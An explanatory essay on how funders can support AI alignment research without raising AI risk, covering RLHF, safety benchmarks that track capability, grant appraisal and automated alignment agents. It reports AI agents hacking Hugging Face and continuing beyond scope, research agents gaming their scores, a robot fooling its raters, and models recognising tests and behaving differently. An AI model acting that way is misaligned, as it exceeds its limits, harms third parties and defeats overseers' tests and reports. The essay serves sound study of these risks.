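# How to promote AI alignment in the public interest without making AI risk worse

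## What alignment work is and how supporting it can do harm

AI alignment is the extent to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts as its developer intended. Alignment work includes technical research that tries to increase alignment, for instance by training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and research that helps people notice when a system is misaligned. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for this work because a powerful system that does something nobody wanted could cause large-scale harm. Their support can also do harm. A research grant may speed up the development of more dangerous systems, or lead officials to believe that a system is safer than it is. A political campaign for stricter rules may mobilise people who oppose them.

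The word "alignment" has several meanings, and the choice between them matters to anyone who funds the work. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) use what they call a minimal definition, under which a system is aligned if its behaviour matches the wishes of a particular actor. They take that actor to be the developer rather than the user, because companies generally limit what their chatbots will do for customers. Other researchers use more demanding definitions. Under a maximal definition, such as the one Guest and colleagues quote from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, an aligned agent "does what it morally ought to do".

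Suppose a secret police force builds a system to pick out dissidents from camera footage, and the system works exactly as its builders hoped. It is aligned in the minimal sense but badly misaligned in the maximal one. More alignment is therefore not necessarily good under the minimal definition, whereas under the maximal definition it is always good because alignment already means good outcomes.

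Other definitions take alignment to mean avoiding certain failures. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call a sufficiently powerful system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. Official usage tends to blur these senses. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) gives the British government's definition, which is steering systems to act as "we" intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviours. This does not settle who "we" are, or what follows when the intended behaviour is itself harmful.

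### Why the same technique makes a chatbot safer and more useful

Anyone who uses a chatbot has seen the results of alignment work. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like it. One user might paste in a tenancy agreement and ask for a summary, while another might ask for instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot becomes more useful if the raters prefer accurate summaries, and safer if they prefer a refusal to give the pathogen instructions. Researchers have used the same procedure for both purposes.

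Training can have one of these two effects without the other, depending on what the raters reward. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to be harmless. Guest and colleagues relay the account of Nathan Labenz, who tested that early version. When he played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release this version, but the case shows that training a model to do what people ask can raise one kind of risk until further training lowers it.

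AI systems pose two kinds of risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm that nobody intended. For example, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI brought in outside organisations to analyse the breach. Misuse risk is the risk of harm that somebody deliberately uses the system to cause, like the imagined user with the pathogen. Both risks tend to grow with a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do and how well, whether or not anybody wants it to do those things. A model that can plan a long series of steps can do more damage by accident than one that can only finish a sentence, and it is more useful to a criminal.

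Companies have good reason to make their models helpful, since customers pay for helpfulness. Their reasons to reduce large-scale risk are weaker, partly because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. A developer may collect much of the value its system creates, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Guest and colleagues consider this plausible, though they say they have not tried to assess how far it holds for actual firms.

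A public funder therefore needs to consider a grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway. Even a grant for excellent research may add very little safety if someone else would soon have funded the same work. Suppose a foundation spends £1 million on a method that makes chatbots follow instructions better, and a company would have paid for the same method three months later. Users get the improvement slightly sooner, and the company saves £1 million that it can spend on training its next model.

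### Who promotes alignment, and what they want

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science department, describes itself on its website as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It supports outside research mainly through a fund that began in 2025. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The aims, according to its *Our priority research areas*, are to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them.

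Ministers also support alignment research because they want more people to use AI. When the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first grants in February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a way to overcome it. The same research often serves both security and adoption. The two aims conflict when the research finds problems, because a government that wants more people to use AI has a reason to prefer reassuring results. The government's support is also not assured from year to year. In February the department promised a second round for the summer, but the institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

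Foundations now spend on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, roughly ten times the first round of the British fund. These figures cover more than alignment, since they include technical AI safety, security, and the training and recruitment of people for the field. The foundation is increasing its spending quickly because its staff think that AI with transformative effects may arrive within a few years, and because they want research organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations.

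Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading AI companies, or else to find out why alignment is hard. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving approved another grant, of $10 million, within 12 days. If the funders are right about how soon powerful AI will arrive, delay is harmful. But quick approval gives outsiders less time to look for ways a project could do harm.

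Companies fund alignment work in their own laboratories and outside them. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the British fund, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans and that would still matter if today's methods stopped working on stronger systems. It also says that its money does not influence which projects are chosen. These reasons are respectable, but OpenAI sells AI systems and gains from a reputation for care. The OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme, "AI Resilience", for technical work that increases AI's benefits and reduces its risks.

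Campaign groups mostly want more time instead. PauseAI calls for a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and Stop AI opposes superintelligence, AI that would far surpass them. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, argues in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners should neither trust the industry nor let it set the narrative, and he objects to colleagues who sort AI companies into good and bad. On that view, a safety team inside a leading company may lend credibility to a race that ought to stop. Many alignment researchers work in such teams and believe they can do more good there. The disagreement matters to funders because the two camps would spend the same money in opposite ways.

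### Four problems with supporting research

In December 2023, Guest and colleagues published *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They advise what they call public-interest institutions: governments, international bodies and foundations that try to act for society as a whole and might spend heavily on alignment. Their advice covers technical work that makes systems more aligned or helps keep misaligned systems out of use, as well as funding or institutional support for such work.

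They identify four ways in which supporting alignment work could increase the risks it is meant to reduce. In the relative progress problem, alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. In the false sense of security problem, it makes people believe that risk is lower than it is. In the dangerous valley problem, a system becomes safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain. In the bad principal problem, a well-aligned system obeys someone who wants to use it to do harm. "Principal" is the economist's word for the person on whose behalf an agent acts.

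Parts of this list are older than the paper. In 2020, Critch and Krueger examined 29 directions of AI research and discussed the possible side effects of each. They included research that might have bad effects because excluding it would have left them with "a very empty document". They also warned that safety methods which work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues added a version that grant-makers can use, with remedies for each problem.

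Guest and colleagues are confident that institutions can avoid or reduce the four problems well enough for support of alignment to remain very beneficial, and they want more of it. This is an expert judgement, without an estimate of the size of the harms or the benefits, and it depends on the remedies being carried out. A foundation can ask outside experts to criticise a proposal before funding it. But Guest and colleagues also recommend measures against both the dangerous valley and the bad principal that only governments can take, such as licensing AI developers and controlling access to the huge clusters of computers that train the most powerful models.

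So part of the case for funding alignment depends on politics, which the paper does not cover. Political work has its own risks. A visible campaign can cause a backlash by alarming the public in ways its organisers did not want, or by prompting a rich industry to organise against it. Political work can also end in regulatory capture, where policy comes to serve a particular group, usually the regulated industry, instead of the public. The evidence on both risks has to come from what happened when AI safety entered politics, and from older movements such as the climate movement.

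### From specialist research to elections, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 heads of government took up the subject, though it remained largely a matter for experts. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of China, the United States and the United Kingdom acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In October President Biden issued an executive order that included transparency requirements for AI, and the British institute began recruiting staff from the leading companies. The following year the European Union passed its AI Act, which included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had championed.

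These gains came from what Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the "inside game": research, advice and jobs in government. They proved fragile, as the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order and, by late 2025, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act. In August 2025 opponents of regulation started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A few activists went on hunger strike that year to protest against the development of superintelligence.

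Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent money on the US midterm elections of November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, with wins and losses for each. Public First's funders include Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so the contest was not simply between the industry and its critics.

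Public opinion of AI had also worsened. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI will do society more harm than good, but that doesn't show support for alignment research. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes successful candidates who campaigned on unease about data centres and on the influence of technology billionaires. Advocates of alignment had a much larger audience than before, but that audience had its own worries.

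Someone with money or influence to use faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order. The first is which research lowers risk more than it speeds up AI. When results arrive, somebody has to check whether they justify people's confidence in them, and then whether a safer system will tempt its developer to release it too early or serve a harmful owner. Researchers and funders must also decide whether to publish a finding, and whether to act alone when others disagree. The next choices are political: what to ask lawmakers for, whether to advise officials or build a public movement, which messages won't split opinion by party, and whether to spend money on elections. The last is how to protect the agenda from companies and donors, although an institution that accepts their money faces that problem from the start.

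## Choosing research that lowers risk more than it speeds up AI

A research project may produce better safeguards, but it may also speed up the development of the systems that need them. Anyone choosing between proposals has to compare these two effects. The relative progress problem occurs when the speedup outweighs the improvement in safeguards. Guest and colleagues list this problem first of four because they expect it to do the most harm, though they did not try to rank the problems rigorously.

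Suppose a model that can help design a pathogen would arrive in January 2028, and a reliable way to make such a model refuse would arrive in January 2029. If a grant brings the refusal method forward by six months but also brings the model forward by nine, the dangerous period between the two grows from twelve months to fifteen.

### How alignment research advances capabilities

Alignment research can speed up AI most directly by making it more profitable. People will pay more for a chatbot that does what they ask, and its developer can spend the income on training a more capable successor. Competitors may then invest more too. Guest and colleagues cite a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and turned much more of its attention to AI products. Research aimed purely at reducing risk can have the same effect, because a company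 that thinks its model is safer will let customers use it for more things. Useful systems also help developers build the next ones, for example by improving training algorithms and data.

Alignment research can also produce ideas that capabilities researchers use. Safety researchers hope to detect deception using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's internal workings. In 2023, a team working on models that can handle longer texts wrote that their design "would not have been possible" without inspiration from this field. Guest and colleagues doubt that such unintended contributions matter much overall, because thousands of people are already trying to make AI more capable, and an idea from a safety laboratory adds little to what they would find themselves.

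Finally, researchers can spend safety money on capabilities work. Safety and capabilities research need the same computers and skills, and reasonable people disagree about which projects count as which. An applicant who wants to build a better reasoning model can describe it as a more reliable one. Guest and colleagues think safety money is most likely to go to capabilities work when a funder gives out large sums under a broad or vague definition of safety, and they worry about loosely specified proposals for a "Manhattan project" or a "CERN" for AI safety. They also mention that talk of AI's dangers can make people keener to build it, though that matters more for public communication than for choosing research.

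### The dispute over human feedback

The people involved in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that made chatbots both safer and more useful, have argued publicly about it. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had first written about the idea in 2015, when most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. At OpenAI he considered a trial with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human ratings would be more convincing. After the trial succeeded, a larger team applied the method to language models, finishing its first such project in 2019, and colleagues later used the results in OpenAI's products.

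Christiano's reasons were about safety. He thought researchers could not work productively on the harder problems of alignment until they had built the basic solution and could watch it fail. More ambitious proposals needed the same machinery. One of them was debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes.

When Christiano wrote his defence, ChatGPT had been out for two months and critics were blaming RLHF for the rush of investment that followed. He replied that the technique had made little difference to profits so far, since imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good example answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also doubted that holding it back would have made AI much safer. Companies would have invested less for a while and then caught up quickly, and he expected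 most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic commenting on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of that to RLHF. The critic added that Anthropic was the only other leading company to have set up the same kind of training, and that it had many of the same staff. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would soon have noticed anyway.

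The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that it would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money was going more directly into general AI and partly because ChatGPT had set Microsoft and Google racing each other. These are guesses by two well-informed people about the effect of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only some unknown share of that effect.

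Other participants looked for evidence about that share. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, but it may also have changed the training data. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outside observer guessed, then RLHF was worth a great deal of money. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, noting that older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Nobody in the discussion had inside knowledge that could settle the question.

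Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his point about timing applies to the harm too, since the commercial products also came sooner. The case for RLHF therefore depends on what safety researchers did with their head start. Christiano acknowledged that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He also acknowledged that researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF. Funders can apply the same test to a new proposal by asking what anyone would do with the result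 before a company would have produced it.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Applicants often promise to improve a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. If bigger models score better on it anyway, a higher score is weak evidence that a grant has made AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this was true of the benchmarks and models of the time.

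They started with 26 chat models and a dozen tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. This gave a list of weights, one for each test, called *PC*₁. Each model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its results:

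capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues compared how models ranked by capabilities score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the results below, they scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

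| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
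| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked general ability. More capable models did worse on others. For instance, they were more inclined to flatter the user and knew more about biological weapons.

A benchmark's topic did not reliably predict which group it fell into. For example, two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds a second quantity to the calibration error. If a model is right with probability *p* at a given level of confidence, that quantity is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24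 for a model that is right 60% of the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should mostly work on properties that stay the same or get worse with scale, because companies will improve the others anyway. They add that a benchmark's low correlation with general capabilities does not show that the benchmark is good.

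A reasonable objection to this is that a property can rise with capabilities and still matter for safety. A hospital wants a model that avoids medical misconceptions, even if larger models also avoid them more often. The correlation also compares different models, whereas a grant usually pays for a technique for use on one model. Companies that train the largest models may also do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if progress in safety and capabilities were separate. A property that has improved with scale so far might also stop improving in stronger systems, where it matters most.

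Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They say the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration techniques on a single model, but they doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers devised measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually moved away from them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a more recent example of a comparison within one model. The researchers set AI agents to retrain small models to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and unsupported claims. They tested each model before and after training, and rejected any method that significantly lowered its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. The best methods reduced all ten failures. This supports the objection,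 because it shows that targeted training can improve safety scores without making the model bigger. But the capability check only rules out methods that make a model less capable, and a funder worried about relative progress would also want to know whether a method makes it more capable.

A high correlation is therefore a reason to ask the applicant to run a test on a single model, measuring its capabilities before and after, rather than to refuse the grant. Companies have long since replaced the models that the 2024 figures describe, so an applicant who relies on a benchmark should also recalculate its correlation using current models.

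### How to appraise a proposal

Guest and colleagues suggest that institutions ask how much a project would reduce accident and misuse risks, how much it would increase them, and whether anything could offset the increase. When discussing neglected work, they also ask what would happen without the grant.

An estimate of how much risk a project removes should start from a particular hazard. "Detecting when a model behaves unlike anything seen in testing" is specific enough for a reviewer to see what the project is for, whereas "making models more reliable" could describe almost any AI research. Guest and colleagues list that kind of anomaly detection among the work likely to reduce risk more than it increases usefulness. They also list research on stopping AI systems from seeking unnecessary power, some research on honesty, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a dangerous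 flaw so that researchers can study it. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with these examples, so funders can't safely choose projects from the list alone. The applicant should also say whether the method is likely to work on more capable models.

To estimate the risk added, the funder can go through the routes described above and ask whether the result would make a product more profitable, whether a team trying to build a more capable model would want to read it, and how much of the budget would pay for work that such a team would do anyway. An engineer who works on capabilities may be the best person to answer the second question.

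The counterfactual question usually favours work that companies neglect. Companies neglect risk reduction partly because a company that spends on it is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, and partly because progress is hard to see. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot becomes more helpful, but it is hard to tell whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Neglected work is also more likely to include cheap, useful projects that no one has tried. A foundation that spends heavily will use up the best of these and then have to fund projects that lower risk less relative to how much they speed up AI. Guest and colleagues think such projects can still be worth funding.

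A funder may be able to avoid some of the added risk by narrowing the project, paying for the safety test but not the improved model, or limiting who sees the most sensitive results, though secrecy also has drawbacks. The funder should then estimate the added risk that remains, counting only the changes the applicant has agreed to.

Last, people outside the institution should try to prove the estimates wrong. Guest and colleagues recommend formal "red-teaming", in which experts look for ways the project could fail or do harm, and suggest that institutions publish their general approach so anyone can criticise it. The experts should not work for the applicant or a company that would profit from the result. It also helps if they write down their own estimates before seeing the funder's, since a large disagreement is useful information.

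### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects that cost the same. The numbers here are invented, and a "unit" is just some fixed amount of expected harm. Project A would remove 10 units of risk and add 4, and there is a 50% chance that a company would do the same work without the grant. Project B would remove only 6 units and add 1, with a 10% chance that a company would do it. If the company's version would have had the same effects, the grant makes a difference only when the company would not have acted:

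net value = (risk removed − risk added) × (1 − chance that it would have happened anyway)

| | Risk removed | Risk added | Chance it would have happened anyway | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 | 50% | 3 |
| Project B | 6 | 1 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Project A, if it adds more risk | 10 | 11 | 50% | −0.5 |

Project B is the better grant, even though Project A removes more risk. Project A would be worth more than B if the chance that a company would do it without the grant were below 25%. Mitigation could also make A the better grant, but the foundation would have to cut A's added risk from 4 units to less than 1.

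If Project A adds 11 units of risk, a 50% chance that a company would have done it anyway halves the expected harm but can't turn it into a benefit. So the chance that someone else would do the work is a reason to pass over a good project, but a poor excuse for funding a harmful one.

The formula leaves out what the company does with the money it saves. If the company would have paid for Project A but instead spends that money on capabilities work that adds 2 units of risk, the expected added risk is half of that, or 1 unit, and A's net value falls from 3 to 2. The formula also assumes that without the foundation, the work would have happened at the same time or not at all. In the RLHF case, the likely alternative was the same work a year or two later, so the foundation should count only the risk removed and added because the work came early.

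Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the exercise is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions separately. Two reviewers who disagree about Project A may find that they agree about its benefits and differ only on whether a company would have paid for it, which they can check by asking some companies.

### What public funders ask applicants

The British fund for alignment research described earlier received more than 800 applications in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute judged each one on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Under The Alignment Project's guidance, relevant research must fit the fund's objectives, preferably in its priority areas. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and worked with the applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how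 the research would lead to the intended result (the "theory of change"). Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

Through a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" and has a clear path to impact. Applicants have a reason to say that their work depends on the money, so a funder could check by asking whether they have applied elsewhere and whether any company is already working on the problem.

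A two-stage process like the Alignment Project's makes a full appraisal practical. Estimating the added risk from 800 proposals would take a great deal of expert time, and most of them will be rejected for other reasons. A funder could ask every applicant for a paragraph on how the work might speed up AI, then make numerical estimates and consult outside critics only for the hundred or so proposals that reach the shortlist.

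### When AI agents do the research

The answers to these questions are changing because AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. Chen and colleagues had five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on each of ten failures. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single specialised chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure to check whether the improvement carried over. It did for all ten, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

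For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from their results, while the humans had only one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 tries, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim a direct comparison. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants were paid $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, five agents working for two days would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training.

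A company may well do work this cheap without a grant. Two of the paper's three authors have Anthropic affiliations, and in an early trial they used one of the company's models to retrain an unfinished version of another. In about 60 hours the agent reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Suppose Project B in the example aims to reduce a failure that existing benchmarks measure well, and agents raise the chance of a company doing it anyway from 10% to 60%. Its net value then falls from 4.5 to 2, which is less than Project A's. Agents also let a university team with little money do far more than before, and Chen and colleagues have published their code, so not every such project has become pointless. But the grant application needs a better explanation of why nobody else would pay for the work.

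The estimate of how much risk the research removes also needs care. The agents improved scores on ten known failures, but Chen and colleagues warn that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use. They did not check whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks. They caught an agent cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. However, the monitors ran on the same Claude model as the agents, and the agents did little to hide their cheating.

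Agents that propose a method, test it and try again could presumably work on capabilities as well as alignment. Chen and colleagues fear that automation may improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their own experiments took half an hour each, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each test for it would take days. A grant for better research agents could therefore worsen the relative progress problem. How much risk such a project adds depends heavily on whether its tools are more useful for alignment than for everything else.

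For now, people still have to decide what the agents should aim at. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans then refine those methods. This makes it more valuable to fund tests for failures that nobody can yet measure, and research where no simple score exists. Agents may be least trustworthy on research without a simple score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that agents' work on such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a system that it has failed to align.

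## Checking that safety results do not create false confidence

A developer can trust an unsafe system even when people, rather than AI agents, have done all the alignment research. Guest and colleagues list this problem as a false sense of security. They worry mainly about those who decide whether to release a system, such as company executives and regulators, but also that the public might stop asking for safeguards if it thought the danger had passed.

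### How safety work can mislead people

The simplest mistake is to think that a system is more aligned than it is. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so the people rating it thought it had succeeded. Safeguards against misuse can also prove weaker than expected. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after internet trolls got it to post abuse. A safeguard may also cover only part of a danger. If a company trains a model not to advise on using viruses as weapons, its executives may not realise that the model would still advise on using other pathogens.

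As Critch and Krueger warned, a method that works on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that RLHF depends on accurate human feedback, which people can't give on work far beyond their own abilities. If RLHF makes current chatbots polite and reliable, lawmakers may conclude that AI in general is under control and drop rules they would need for later systems.

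Companies can also mislead people through safety-washing, which means presenting work as a safety gain when it mainly improves their reputation or their models' general capabilities. They may do this to avoid regulation or a boycott, or because work that only looks helpful can be cheaper than work that helps. Scores on many safety benchmarks have risen with general ability, so a company can present an ordinary model improvement as progress on safety without saying anything false. Safety-washing also hurts researchers who do good work, because outsiders can't tell whom to reward. Motives are hard to prove, so outsiders will usually learn more by checking a claim than by arguing about why a company made it.

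### Did Bing's misbehaviour do good?

Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft's failure to fix its Bing chatbot before releasing it in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned. But RLHF might not work on much more capable systems, so a well-behaved Bing could have given people false confidence about those systems. Instead, its misbehaviour made more people aware of alignment and did little harm.

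Part of this is plausible. Guest and colleagues cite press coverage to show that awareness grew, but they don't show that a better-behaved chatbot would have reassured anyone, or that the alarm changed what a company or government did. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed a statement on extinction risk in the same year, so it would be hard to isolate Bing's effect. The alarm may also have been short-lived. If a company responds to bad publicity by training away the visible fault, the public gets the same false reassurance a little later.

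The argument also depends on the failure being visible, mild and easy to correct. OpenAI's agents also drew attention to alignment when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but another company suffered the break-in. The Bing case is a good reason to publicise failures, but not to leave them in a product. Developers can raise awareness at less risk by publishing the faults they find in testing, or by studying "model organisms", the deliberately flawed models described earlier.

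### Models that can tell a test from real use

The most worrying version of the problem is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model deliberately behaves well during training so that its developer will release it. In 2023 Guest and colleagues described this as hypothetical, because existing systems did not seem capable of sophisticated deception. Researchers have since found that models can detect when someone is testing them, which is one of the abilities deceptive alignment would require.

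In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering both chatbot conversations and longer tasks by AI agents, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a real need. Their main measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

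These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite some evidence from other researchers on unprompted awareness. In scheming experiments by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are probably underestimates, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

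Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test recognition changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a study in which models trained on texts about testing procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, since it might behave worse in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, warns that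 researchers need to say which kind of awareness they have measured.

None of this proves that a released model has been hiding a plan. Dung and Mai call the evidence for deceptive alignment tentative. But test recognition makes a good result less reassuring even if deception is rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. An aligned model always passes a certain test, and a misaligned one passes only 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

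(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does. Its pass rate rises from 10% to 55%, and a model that passes has about a 12% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model recognises the test every time, that chance stays at 20%, so the developer learns nothing from the test.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

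Developers can partly get around this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Großmann quotes an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope and that it should continue anyway. Without statements like that, investigators would find it much harder to tell whether a system had misunderstood its instructions or ignored them.

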